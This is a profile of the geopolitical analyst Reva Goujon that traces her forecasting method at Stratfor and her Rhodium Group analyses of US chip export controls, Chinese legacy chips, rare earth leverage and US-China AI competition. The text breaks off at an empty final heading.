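# Reva Goujon: from geopolitical forecasting at Stratfor to China and AI analysis at Rhodium Group

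## Education and years at Stratfor, from 2004

Reva Goujon is an American geopolitical analyst who works on the technology rivalry between the United States and China. She spent more than 15 years at Stratfor, a forecasting firm in Austin, Texas, where she became Vice President of Global Analysis. She then worked at the consultancy Martin+Crumpton Group before joining Rhodium Group, a research and advisory firm known for its work on China, where she is now a director.

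At Stratfor, Goujon learned geopolitical forecasting, which means predicting how states will act from lasting constraints such as geography, resources, population and trade, usually for paying clients. Forecasters of this kind give less weight to what a president says on a given day than to what the country can afford, reach or defend. Her later work applies that habit to export controls, government rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Many recent controls concern compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Chips are physical goods, so a government that wants to hold back a rival's AI industry can start by refusing licences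 to ship them.

Goujon studied government as an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin and then took a master's in security studies at Georgetown University, according to Rhodium Group's staff page, *Reva Goujon*. She joined Stratfor in 2004, according to Stratfor's *Reva Goujon* (2022). She wrote there as Reva Bhalla until at least July 2015 and had switched to Reva Goujon by July 2016.

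### The firm and its method

George Friedman founded Stratfor in 1996. The firm made money from individual and enterprise subscriptions to its online publication, Worldview, and from advisory work for companies, according to Small Wars Journal's *Stratfor*. It drew wide press attention in 1999, when it ran an online Kosovo Crisis Center during the NATO airstrikes. Its members included Fortune 500 companies, universities and private individuals. Friedman served as chief executive and then chairman until he resigned in May 2015, according to Geopolitical Futures' *Toward a New Geopolitical Model*.

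Stratfor told its customers, "We are not journalists," and offered to explain what events meant, how they limited governments' choices, and what the headlines would look like a week or a decade later. RealClearWorld's *On Forecasting* (2014), a column on the firm's approach, argues that an analyst can forecast a good deal about the world a future president's foreign policy team will face, even though nobody can predict the team's philosophical leanings. Stratfor's analysts therefore worked out how geography, economics and technology limited what an individual leader could do.

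Goujon herself wrote a step-by-step account of how to do this. Bhalla (2015), in *Quantum Geopolitics*, borrowed an image from the physicist Richard Feynman, in which a particle may take many paths, each with its own probability amplitude. She likened a state's future to that. The physics is decoration, really, and the procedure works without it:

1. Find the constants that have shaped the country's behaviour whoever ruled it, such as a need for access to the sea, or mountains that make it expensive to move goods.
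2. Treat the country's history as a laboratory. Under what conditions did the state prosper, fail, or stay out of bigger states' collisions?
3. Describe the present in the light of that history, with detail from literature, poetry and song.
4. Look ahead, asking what the constraints rule out and where other states' interests will help or block this one. She warned that at this stage "extrapolation is deadly".
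5. Assign a probability, and test the assumptions every day against incoming intelligence.

The results went into forecasts for the decade, the year and the quarter, with each shorter-term forecast adjusting the next longer one. *How Grading Our Work Makes Us Better Forecasters* (Harnagel, 2017) describes how the firm graded itself at the time. Every December, Stratfor's researchers, rather than its analysts, divided the annual forecast by region and graded each assertion as a hit, a miss or "wait and see", based only on the published wording. Each section received a letter grade from A+ to F.

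Harnagel's own example, a forecast that Beijing will increase cooperation with Moscow on energy, military coordination and cyber-technology, contains three assertions, and even a small increase in each would presumably count as a hit. The grades do not distinguish hard forecasts from easy ones. They also do not use the probabilities in Goujon's fifth step, so an analyst who thought an event 60 per cent likely would earn the same grade as one who thought it 95 per cent likely. Harnagel reported more hits than misses every year, but gave no count.

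Sources differ on how much Goujon contributed to this method. A promotional biography on the website M&A Community, written while she worked at Martin+Crumpton, credits her with "a central role" in developing it. An older Stratfor biography, reproduced in the database LittleSis, says only that she oversaw country assessments and ensured that everything the firm published fitted "the established analytical framework". The firm was eight years old when she arrived, and Friedman had built it around forecasting from the start. The safest reading is that she enforced the method, wrote it down and probably refined it.

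### From regional analyst to vice president

Her first subjects were the Middle East and South Asia. These included Hezbollah, Iranian-sponsored militant networks, Turkish and Syrian politics, and Indian military affairs, according to an undated profile on the speakers' site eSpeakers from her time as Director of Analysis. By then she had also taken charge of Latin American coverage, with a focus on Venezuela, Brazil and Mexico. Zawya (2012), a Middle Eastern business news site, called her director of global analysis that April. By August 2014 she was Vice President of Global Analysis, running a team of analysts around the world and advising companies in fields as different as defence and agriculture.

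Syria gave her an early public test. By May 2011 the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt had fallen, protest had spread across Syria, and many people expected Bashar al-Assad to go next. Bhalla (2011), in *Making Sense of the Syrian Crisis*, declined to forecast it. The regime, she argued, stood on four pillars:

- the Assad clan's hold on power
- unity among the Alawites, the minority sect to which the clan belongs
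- Alawite control of the military and intelligence services
- the Baath party's political monopoly

If any one of them fell, the regime would face a crisis of survival. All four were still standing.

She put most weight on the army. By her figures, Alawites made up roughly 7 per cent of the population but some 70 per cent of the 200,000 career soldiers and perhaps 80 per cent of officers. Most air force pilots were Sunni, but Alawites controlled the ground crews' logistics and communications, so dissenting pilots could not act alone. She therefore rejected the comparison with Tunisia, where the army had quickly removed an unpopular leader. Some 230 of the Baath party's roughly two million members had resigned in protest. She also cited outside support, as Turkey, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Iran generally preferred Assad to the disorder that might follow.

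The regime lasted another thirteen years. It collapsed in late 2024, an event that the foreword to *Turkey Defense Journal 5* counts among those that challenged many assumptions about the region. So Goujon was right to resist the expectation of a quick fall, and she had said what would change her mind. The analysis was a weaker guide to what came next. It contains no forecast of civil war, and the outside support gave way quickly in at least one case. She had judged that Turkey had neither the influence to bring about meaningful change in Syria nor much wish to do so "at this time". Two years later Kaplan and Bhalla (2013), in *Turkey's Geographical Ambition*, wrote that Turkey's leaders had wrongly believed they could mould a Sunni opposition to replace Assad. (Robert Kaplan was then the firm's chief geopolitical analyst.)

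Goujon also used Turkey as the worked example in her 2015 column on method. That week Turkey had bombed both Islamic State forces and Kurdish rebels and was preparing a buffer zone in northern Syria. Goujon saw this as the return of an old pattern, though it looked like a sharp break with years of caution. She traced Turkish interest in the area from the Seljuk conquest of Aleppo in the 11th century to the young republic's recovery of what is now Hatay province, on the Syrian border. She forecast that Turkey would extend its formal and informal boundaries beyond Anatolia, and that Syria, in the middle of a civil war, could not stop it. Iran might block Turkey further east, through Kurdistan, and the United States would help up to a point.

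Then, on 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan and failed within a day. Goujon (2016), in *A Coup as Audacious as Turkey's Future*, set out the consequences within the week. In the column, which Stratfor (2016) had published a day before RealClearWorld ran it, she predicted:

- another pervasive purge, with Erdogan using the label of the Gulenist movement, his former Islamist allies, to catch dissenters of every kind
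- a faster push to rewrite the constitution and strengthen the presidency
- muted European objections, because European governments wanted to keep their migration deal with Ankara
- a weakened army and a distracted government, which would give Kurdish separatists, Syria, Iran and Russia more room to challenge Turkey
- in the long run, continued expansion, whether or not Erdogan stayed in charge

The purge Goujon predicted did happen, and Westera's *The 2016 Turkish Coup Attempt* describes it as extensive, reaching the civil service as well as the military. This was the easiest prediction on her list, since the government had already arrested nearly 3,000 soldiers and dismissed 2,700 judges when she wrote. Her constitutional forecast was harder to make, and it held up when Turkish voters approved an executive presidency in April 2017. The last two predictions are harder to judge. Turkish troops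 crossed into northern Syria less than six weeks after the coup attempt, which fits well with her long-run claim but poorly with her prediction that Turkey would be distracted.

Goujon's reasoning is also somewhat inconsistent here. In 2015 she insisted that her sketch of Turkey was not "static or deterministic", but a year later she wrote that Turkey was on its course "because geopolitics wills it". Her forecast of expansion is hard to prove wrong because it gives no date or limit, so any retreat can be treated as a temporary setback.

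### Iran, the critics and the stolen emails

The same problem affects a forecast that Stratfor advertised for years, though Goujon did not sign it. According to Stratfor's *Chronology: The Journey Toward a U.S.-Iran Detente Continues* (2014), the firm forecast in 2010 that the United States and Iran would reach an accord, and met widespread scepticism. The two sides struck a preliminary nuclear deal in November 2013, and Iran and six powers concluded the full one on 14 July 2015. Stratfor then wrote in *Chronology: Attaining the Iranian Nuclear Deal* (2015) that it had "long maintained" that a deal was inevitable. But the March 2010 passage it reprinted is much more tentative. It raises the idea of redefining the Iranian question as a third option besides accepting an Iranian bomb or going to war, and describes the exercise as one in "geopolitical theory". Friedman did predict an accord in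 a 2011 book. That was still a good early call, but a less certain one than the firm later suggested.

Outside criticism of Stratfor peaked after a security failure. Fortune's *WikiLeaks 2.0* (2012) reported that hackers, apparently from the AntiSec wing of the group Anonymous, broke into the firm's computers in late 2011. In February 2012 WikiLeaks began publishing Stratfor's emails, more than five million of them according to Time. Stratfor responded that some may have been tampered with, according to Forrester's *WikiLeaks And Stratfor Make The Case For More Data Encryption*.

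Max Fisher, an associate editor at The Atlantic, thought the firm's marketing had fooled the hackers. In *Stratfor Is a Joke and So Is Wikileaks for Taking It Seriously* (The Atlantic, 2012), he wrote that the theory that had helped make Stratfor well known in 1999 "was discredited long ago". According to that theory, the American bombing of Iraq in December 1998 was cover for a failed US-backed coup. Reason's *The Wiki Stratfor Dump* quotes a milder assessment by a Christian Science Monitor writer, who had read dozens of Stratfor's reports and found some "wildly speculative", some "accurate but banal" and others intriguing. This seems a fairer summary than Fisher's, which relied on one old example.

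Harnagel's 2017 column was not written as a reply to Fisher, but it comes closest to one because it names the firm's errors. Stratfor had wrongly expected Britain to vote to remain in the European Union in 2016. It had also failed to foresee the protests that brought a pro-Western government to power in Ukraine in 2014, and the Russian military action that followed. Harnagel wrote that more of the firm's misses were of this second kind, events that were not "on our radar". That is a damaging admission for a firm that sells forecasts, and line-by-line grading is poorly suited to catching such misses because it covers only what the firm wrote.

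### Technology enters the forecasts

Near the end of her time at Stratfor, Goujon applied the method to AI, starting, as usual, with population. In *AI and the Return of Great Power Competition* (Goujon, 2018), she argued that ageing countries with shrinking workforces and little willingness to accept immigrants would turn to machine learning to keep their economies growing. The technology was also improving fast, partly because graphics processors and custom chips made training cheaper.

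She judged that the United States led in hardware, research and commercial AI. China had far more data, hundreds of billions of dollars in state-backed funding and fewer privacy concerns, and it aimed to lead the world by 2030, but it was "critically lagging" in semiconductors. She expected Europe to struggle to keep up with either country, though its market was large enough for it to regulate companies from both. She forecast a much more "balkanized" market for technology firms, as Western governments restricted Chinese technology, Brussels regulated American companies and Beijing exported its own model of digital control.

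She discussed one policy tool, scrutiny of Chinese investment in sensitive Western industries, but did not forecast controls on the sale of AI chips, even though she had identified chips as the area where China was most exposed. In a 2019 talk to commercial property developers, which their trade association, NAIOP, wrote up, she still presented ageing, technology, changing trade and great-power competition as the forces behind a "global inflection point". She left Stratfor for Martin+Crumpton Group after more than 15 years.

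## The move to Rhodium Group and work on US chip controls, to 2024

Goujon was managing director and head of strategic intelligence at Martin+Crumpton Group, which advises companies on strategy and risk. According to M&A Community, part of her job was to match the firm's research and intelligence collection to what its clients needed to know.

Given her long stay at Stratfor, Goujon moved to Martin+Crumpton in 2019 at the earliest. She spent at most about three years there, because within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 she appeared on a Gallup podcast, *Reva Goujon on Russia*, as a senior manager at Rhodium Group, the rank at which it had hired her. By October 2023 she was a director, according to Jaramillo in *The latest U.S. chip export controls*, an interview for the news site The China Project.

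On the podcast, which was about Russia, she said she expected Beijing to comply with sanctions on Russia in the short term, partly because it feared the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Washington had used the rule against Huawei, the Chinese phone and network company, and she thought it had crippled the firm. That October, Rhodium's analysts wrote that Beijing had chosen to comply.

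Rhodium's China practice writes public and private research for companies, governments, think tanks and philanthropic bodies. Goujon leads client work for its corporate advisory team, which helps companies plan around China, so her clients probably include multinationals affected by chip controls. Rhodium's 2024 report on older chips states that the firm takes no compensation from companies the report may mention. That assurance is useful, but it does not cover trade associations or unnamed companies with the same interests. If the business model influences the research, it probably does so through the choice of subject. The papers spend far more space on lost sales, compliance burdens and retaliation against multinationals than on whether the controls make anyone safer.

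### The October 2022 controls and what they would cost

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued the broadest export controls in decades, by the reckoning of CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis from a Washington think tank. The rules aimed to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China and to stop Chinese firms from making their own. (Engineers label chipmaking processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.) BIS acted at several points of the supply chain:

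- Exporters needed a licence to sell China high-performance chips such as Nvidia's A100, or computers containing them.
- They also needed one for chipmaking equipment, the machines used to manufacture semiconductors, if a Chinese plant would use it for processors at 16/14 nanometres or below, or for advanced memory.
- US citizens and residents could not help such plants without a licence. Japanese and Dutch engineers at non-US companies could still service the same machines, as Lawfare, a legal affairs site, pointed out.
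- BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to 28 supercomputing organisations. It also gave other Chinese firms 60 days to show that their purchases had no military use. Those that failed would go on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which US goods may be sold only with a licence.

Rhodium published its response, *Freeze-in-Place*, the same month. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, who studied the semiconductor supply chain at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, collaborated on it and on most of the firm's later chip papers. *Freeze-in-Place* estimated how much US equipment makers would lose each year, using two methods and two assumptions about how widely BIS would apply the rules.

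| Plants under the controls | Loss judged by plants' capacity | Loss judged by plants' spending |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned only | $1.4 billion | $2.8–3.1 billion |
| All in China | $5.2 billion | $4.6–4.7 billion |

The capacity method, which Rhodium Group set out in an appendix, starts from the China revenue of four US toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Teradyne. Together they earned $16.2 billion a year there. Chinese-owned plants at 22 nanometres or below held about 8.8 per cent of China's chipmaking capacity, and 8.8 per cent of $16.2 billion is $1.4 billion. Adding foreign-owned plants, such as Samsung's, raises the share to 32 per cent and the loss to $5.2 billion. (The analysts used 22 nanometres because a plant at that level would need controlled technology for its next upgrade.)

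The spending method uses forecasts of what the plants would spend on equipment. Chinese-owned plants would spend $5.1 billion in 2022 and $4.6 billion in 2023, and the US share of that, about 60 per cent, gives the figures in the table. The narrow range is 9 to 19 per cent of the four companies' $16.2 billion in sales in China, and the broad range is 28 to 32 per cent. Total spending on chipmaking equipment in China was larger, at $24.3 billion in 2021.

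These estimates of the business that the rules would remove assumed that nothing else would change, but much did, and Chinese plants rushed to stockpile. Two years later, Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* (December 2024) reported that foreign toolmakers had enjoyed historic sales in China since the controls began. The average price of the lithography machines that China imported, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, had risen by more than 200 per cent. The price of comparable machines from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, had risen by only about 20 per cent worldwide, so Chinese buyers were evidently choosing more advanced models.

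Sales might have been higher still without the controls, so the boom does not refute the estimates. But the 2022 note also warned that toolmakers might grow too cautious and sell less than the rules allowed, and that warning would have been a poor basis for a client's plans.

### More controls, restraint and retaliation

In 2022 the analysts correctly told clients to expect more controls. This was not hard to predict, because the White House was already preparing outbound investment screening, under which a government reviews or bans its own investors' deals in sensitive foreign industries. The analysts also expected Washington to put more pressure on allies to match its rules.

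Some US officials said they did not want to destroy American sales in China. If Chinese chipmaking stayed crippled, Chinese companies would have to keep buying American chips, which would give Washington leverage. Rhodium's analysts replied that this would work only if the United States used the foreign direct product rule sparingly. China's big technology companies were designing AI chips alongside phones and household devices, so any of them might be blacklisted as Huawei had been, and a blacklisted company could no longer depend on American chips.

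The analysts thought Beijing had few good options for retaliating. Restricting rare earths would hurt Chinese exports and push buyers to find other suppliers, much as Europe was reducing its reliance on Russian energy. Punishing multinationals would drive away investment that China still needed. They expected an incremental response, such as blocking mergers and easing American suppliers out of the Chinese market.

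This was a good account of the costs, but Beijing was more willing to bear them than the analysts suggested. By November 2023 it had banned some products from the US memory maker Micron and restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite, and it later used rare earths to retaliate as well. In *All In*, Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) wrote that Chinese retribution was "on full display" and had done little to temper US policy.

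On 9 August 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. It would require investors to notify the government of some deals and would ban others. *Big Strides in a Small Yard*, which Rhodium Group published that week, explained that the order was aimed at American investors' money and also at the managerial help, contacts and prestige they bring, which export controls do not cover.

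By Rhodium's count, US venture capital investment in China had already fallen 91 per cent, from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.27 billion in 2022, so the analysts paid more attention to how widely the order would apply. Under the draft definition of a "US person", a European company with an American subsidiary might need to follow the rules for its own investments in China. For AI, the Treasury was considering a ban on investing in systems "exclusively used" for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes, but suggested "primarily used" as an alternative. The broader wording could cover many ordinary commercial products. The order also provided for regular reviews of the technologies it covered, and the analysts expected the list to grow.

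### The October 2023 rules

BIS rewrote the chip controls on 17 October 2023, in more than 400 pages. Under the 2022 version, a chip needed both high computing power and a fast connection to other chips before the ban applied. Nvidia had responded within months with the A800, which matched the A100's computing power but had a slower connection. The new test, as Goujon and Kleinhans explained, ignored the connection and used two other measures:

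- *Total processing performance* is 2 × the trillions of multiply-and-add operations a chip can perform per second × the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
- *Performance density* is that total divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

BIS would normally refuse a licence for any chip with a total of 4,800 or more, or with a total of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The A100 has a total of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04, so it fails both tests, as does the A800. The density test stops buyers from combining many small chips to get the power of a banned one. Goujon and Kleinhans read the rules as a warning to Nvidia and its rivals not to bother designing chips for China, because BIS would catch up.

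But China might be able to make its own. A few weeks earlier, Huawei had released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC had presumably made it on older deep ultraviolet lithography machines, since China could not buy newer extreme ultraviolet ones. The older machines can draw such fine patterns only by exposing each layer several times, which is slow and causes errors.

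Goujon and Kleinhans used a simple calculation to show why a phone chip is a poor guide to AI chips. About 600 of Apple's A13 phone processors fit on one silicon wafer, but only 66 of Nvidia's A100s. If 20 random defects each ruin one chip, 580 phone processors (97 per cent) still work, compared with 46 A100s (70 per cent). This slightly overstates the losses, since two defects may land on the same chip. They concluded that SMIC might eventually make AI accelerators this way if it accepted high costs and a lot of waste.

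The new rules were meant to make that harder. BIS extended its controls to deep ultraviolet machines two generations older than the ones the Dutch government restricted, and claimed authority over them even if they contained nothing American. Goujon told Jaramillo that this went beyond what ASML and the Netherlands had expected. She did not think BIS had written the rules in reaction to Huawei's phone, because 400 pages would have taken longer to draft. She also did not think US officials expected to stop China from making advanced chips altogether. She suggested they wanted controls "good enough" to slow China down and make its production inefficient. Maintenance mattered to that goal because machines this complex need engineers on site, software updates and spare parts.

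That standard is sensible but easy to meet, because almost any Chinese success is consistent with the claim that it would have come sooner or cost less without the controls.

In *All In*, Goujon and Kleinhans described the policy as a bet that allies and industry would eventually fall in line, that time was on America's side, and that diplomacy could contain the dispute. They were most doubtful about diplomacy. They also noticed a "seedling" of restrictions on remote access, which means renting compute over the internet from a data centre in another country instead of importing the chips. BIS had asked for public comments on how cloud companies might identify customers training powerful AI models. Goujon warned in the interview that such rules could lead Beijing to retaliate against American cloud companies in China.

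### Legacy chips

The controls did not cover most of the world's chips. Legacy chips, which are made with older processes (28 nanometres or larger under US law), go into cars, appliances and industrial machines. In *Running on Ice*, published in March 2023, Kleinhans, Goujon and colleagues (2023) argued that Chinese firms had plenty of room to grow in legacy chips. Their co-authors were Julia Hess, from Kleinhans's institute, and Lauren Dudley of Rhodium.

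One of their examples was GigaDevice, a Chinese maker of microcontrollers, the small computers built into products such as cars and washing machines. During the pandemic shortage, customers of the European firm STMicroelectronics waited a year or more for deliveries. GigaDevice sold chips that fitted the same sockets, and its microcontroller revenue nearly tripled, from $122 million in 2020 to $363 million in 2021.

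Rhodium later gave this research too much credit, saying it had foreseen that Chinese firms could make advanced phone processors with older lithography machines. In its 2023 summary, Rhodium wrote that Chinese designers of such chips would remain "heavily dependent on foreign-owned foundries", and SMIC proved otherwise within six months.

*Thin Ice* (Goujon, Kleinhans and Gormley, 2024), the fuller study, came out in May 2024. It put China's share of world legacy chip production at about 31 per cent, up from 17 per cent in 2015. (Laura Gormley is a Rhodium analyst who studies Chinese innovation.) A Federal Reserve paper (2025) gives a similar figure of 30 per cent for China's share of capacity, but both papers use data from the industry association SEMI, so their agreement is a weaker check than if their sources were independent.

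The authors then examined four reasons that people in Washington gave for acting:

- Subsidised Chinese plants might flood the market. China had spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry over a decade, but SMIC and its main domestic rival were running at close to the global average rate, so there was no clear glut yet.
- Chinese buyers might drop foreign suppliers. They were starting to, although Chinese-owned firms still met only about 12 per cent of the country's demand for chips of all kinds in 2023.
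- Beijing might withhold chips in a crisis. It had shown that it could do this with materials, as recorded exports of gallium and germanium to the United States and the Netherlands had stayed at zero since the August 2023 restrictions.
- Chinese chips might help hackers. The authors pointed out that a component can be hacked wherever it was made, and they suspected that officials would find cybersecurity a tempting shortcut.

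An ordinary tariff would achieve little. The United States already charged 25 per cent on Chinese semiconductors, but most of them arrive inside other products, so a tariff would have to apply to the component that contains the chip. American manufacturers also had little reason to fill the gap, because a wafer of legacy chips sells for a few hundred dollars, while a wafer of the most advanced chips sells for $20,000 to $50,000.

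Goujon and colleagues made a good forecast, specific enough that it could have proved wrong. They expected that Washington would most probably use trade sanctions on national security grounds, and called export controls a "messier option". They named two laws it might use, one of which lets the US Trade Representative open a case unilaterally. The Biden administration began an investigation of Chinese legacy chip subsidies in late December 2024, according to CEPA's *Legacy Chips*.

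### The December 2024 rules

BIS issued its third round of chip controls on 2 December 2024, seven weeks before Biden left office. It added 140 companies to the Entity List and placed sixteen organisations close to Huawei and SMIC under a stricter version of the foreign direct product rule. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. No Chinese company could yet produce the grade of memory that Huawei was using, so Huawei would have to rely on its stockpile.

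By then Rhodium Group's analysts were blunter about the policy's results, calling it an "uncomfortable truth" that the controls had so far accelerated China's drive to build its own chip industry. Sales at China's five largest listed makers of the main chipmaking machines had grown at an annual rate of at least 30 per cent in each of the previous nine quarters. The analysts still thought the new rules could be effective, provided that Japan, the Netherlands and Germany stopped their companies from servicing the machines China already had.

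Beijing responded within a day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and a week later it opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia. The analysts doubted that it would impose a heavy fine. Nvidia had sold China roughly a million AI chips that year, all below the US limits, and Huawei was reportedly struggling to fill its own orders. China still depended partly on US chips, as some US officials had hoped in 2022, and that dependence was restraining Beijing. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers had nevertheless found enough compute to stay close behind their Western rivals. BIS was betting that this would not last, and the analysts left open whether it would.

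## Widening from chips to the whole AI supply chain, 2025 to August 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend its chip controls to most of the world. The AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS published on 13 January, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could keep buying advanced AI chips freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes still could not. All other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, or more if an approved cloud company built the data centres. A week later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone could download and run. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model at about 4 per cent of the price.

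Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, used the two events to question five assumptions behind US AI policy:

- Chip controls would hold back China's own chip production.
- The United States could confine Chinese AI to its home market.
- Other countries would accept dependence on American chips, clouds and models.
- American developers could stop rivals from copying their expensive models.
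- Electricity demand would grow as fast as demand for AI.

Ben Reynolds studies AI competition and electronics supply chains at Rhodium, and John Larsen leads its research on US energy. Chips, the whole subject of Goujon's earlier papers, were one of five items in this one.

The three authors argued that R1 had not made huge data centres unnecessary, as many had concluded, because rivals would copy DeepSeek's efficiencies and use them to build bigger models. They also checked whether DeepSeek was selling at a loss. Nebius, an outside cloud company, charged $2.40 per million output tokens (word fragments) for R1, compared with DeepSeek's $2.19 and $60 for OpenAI's model, so most of the saving seemed to come from the design. Their view of data centres has held up well, as American companies outspent Chinese ones on them by ten to one in 2025, up from five to one in 2023. They also expected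 heavy changes to the framework, whose caps they thought defied market logic. The Trump administration scrapped it on 13 May, two days before it was due to take effect.

### Chinese-owned assets and rare earths

*The Clawback* (Goujon and Bouchaud, 2025), published on 31 March, examined Chinese ownership of strategic assets. Goujon wrote it with Juliana Bouchaud, a Rhodium analyst who also works on EU-China relations. New mines and chip plants take years to build, so they expected Washington to look for a shortcut in assets that Chinese investors had bought during the 2010s. They used "clawback" to mean using policy to make Chinese ownership of a strategic asset untenable.

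Commerce Department rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), for example, bar Chinese-owned carmakers from selling connected cars in the United States from the 2027 model year. China's Geely owns most of Volvo, the Swedish carmaker, which makes about 16 per cent of its sales in the US. The rules therefore give Geely a reason to sell its stake even if no one orders it to.

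The chip case was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of legacy chips owned by the Chinese electronics manufacturer Wingtech. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and customers including Apple cancelled orders. Wingtech then agreed to sell its assembly business to Luxshare, another Chinese company. That left Apple more dependent on a Chinese supplier, and Wingtech still owned Nexperia. Goujon and Bouchaud thought the case was nearing its climax. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions, and Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations.

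Beijing had more leverage in rare earths, the metals used in high-strength magnets. Sanderson (2026), writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, dates the first wave of controls to April 2025. Under the second, which came on 9 October, a company anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence to export a magnet made outside China, or a product containing one, if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1 per cent of its materials. Nearly all such magnets contain one of the two metals, and they are used in phones, car motors, robots and chipmaking equipment.

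According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a Chinese spokesman presented the rules partly as a response to a US measure of 29 September that extended export controls to affiliates of listed companies. Geopolitechs noted that the provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December. In November, after a trade deal with Washington, China suspended them for a year, according to Huld's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025), and the United States suspended its affiliates rule for the same period.

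In 2022 Rhodium's analysts had told clients that restricting rare earths would mostly hurt China. In October 2025 China won a concession just by threatening restrictions, and lost almost no exports. Buyers also had no short-term alternative, since a new rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that Goujon later cited. The 2022 argument may still prove right over a decade, but it was poor guidance for a company that needed magnets that winter. Goujon's own article was more accurate. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs around the start of 2025, warned that a cornered China would "hunt for leverage", possibly over Taiwan as well.

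### Scoring the AI tech stack

By 2026 Goujon thought that assessments of AI competition covering only chips, cloud computing and models made the United States look stronger than it was. In August Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, tried to measure the whole AI tech stack, the layers of industry that AI depends on, from raw materials to applications. Larsen joined them again, along with Ciel Qi, who studies China's AI industry, and Lauren Piper, who works on trade and supply chains. The title's hubris is the belief that Washington can lock in its lead with what it already does well.

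Rhodium describes the work as independent and names no outside funder. But the acknowledgments include thanks to two colleagues for their part in "the original study", which suggests an earlier and possibly private version.

The authors compare China with what they call the G7+, meaning the G7, the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel taken together. Each side gets a score from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant) on eight layers. The basic rule is to multiply a side's share of world supply by four. In semiconductors the calculation for the G7+ goes like this:

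1. Take ten kinds of chipmaking equipment. The G7+ makes 98 per cent of ion implantation machines, which gives 3.9, and 72 per cent of batch-cleaning machines, which gives 2.9. Lithography, at 100 per cent, gets 4.0. The ten scores average 3.5.
2. Do the same for chipmaking materials (3.7), legacy chips (a 51 per cent share, so 2.0), leading-edge chips (91 per cent, 3.6) and memory (78 per cent, 3.1).
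3. Average the five results: (3.5 + 3.7 + 2.0 + 3.6 + 3.1) ÷ 5 = 3.2. China's score is 0.6.

The authors assigned production to the country where it takes place whenever they could. A processor that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes therefore adds to Taiwan's share, and the United States on its own scores only 0.7 on semiconductors. This supports their claim that American strength in chips depends on partners. But the score leaves out chip design, which they call the most valuable part of the industry.

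For some layers they added the size of each side's market, and for AI models they added tests of capability. The results, with the G7+ score first, were:

- *Critical raw materials* (0.3 to 3.0, China dominant). China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals.
- *Energy* (1.3 to 1.6, China leads). By 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres running American hardware, more than twice the US figure. Huawei's hardware needs about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same computing, which cuts the total to the equivalent of 110 gigawatts, still enough to match the United States.
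- *Semiconductors* (3.2 to 0.6, G7+ dominant). China is catching up in legacy chips, with 40 per cent of world production in 2025, and may reach half by 2030.
- *Cloud infrastructure* (3.1 to 0.9, G7+ dominant). The American share accounts for the bloc's entire score.
- *AI models* (2.7 each, parity).
- *Connectivity infrastructure* (2.3 to 1.7, slight G7+ edge). The two sides are level in mobile network equipment, but G7+ firms laid nearly 90 per cent of new undersea cables from 2020 to 2024.
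- *Connected devices* (1.2 to 2.6, China dominant). Without Chinese parts, Tesla's humanoid robot would cost $131,000 instead of $46,000, according to Morgan Stanley.
- *Digital applications and services* (3.1 to 0.8, G7+ dominant). No Chinese company earns $1 billion a year from subscription software.

The "parity" in AI models comes from averaging capability, where China is behind, with downloads, where it is ahead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023. But in 2025 Chinese developers accounted for 41 per cent of open-weight downloads from Hugging Face, a leading site for such models, and American developers for 31 per cent. That count leaves out OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, which nobody can download.

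Averages are also a poor way to find the weak point in a supply chain, where one missing input can stop everything. ASML's lithography machines, which no Chinese company can yet match, count for as much in the index as batch cleaners. American data centres have a weak point in germanium. China produces about 79 per cent of this minor metal, and the optical fibre that links AI chips needs it, so a shortage could hold up the data centres however well the cloud layer scores. Goujon and colleagues make this point in their text, which handles the problem better than their index does, and they urge governments to trace how a small shortage travels up the stack.

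Market shares also leave out things that are never sold. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* compares the two countries on seven dimensions, four of which (policy, finance, social effects and the military) have no layer in Rhodium's stack. Rhodium argues that supply share shows most directly where productive capacity and know-how are, and says it added other measures where supply share fell short. This argument is reasonable for magnets or phones but weaker for AI models.

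### Why China would need foreign markets

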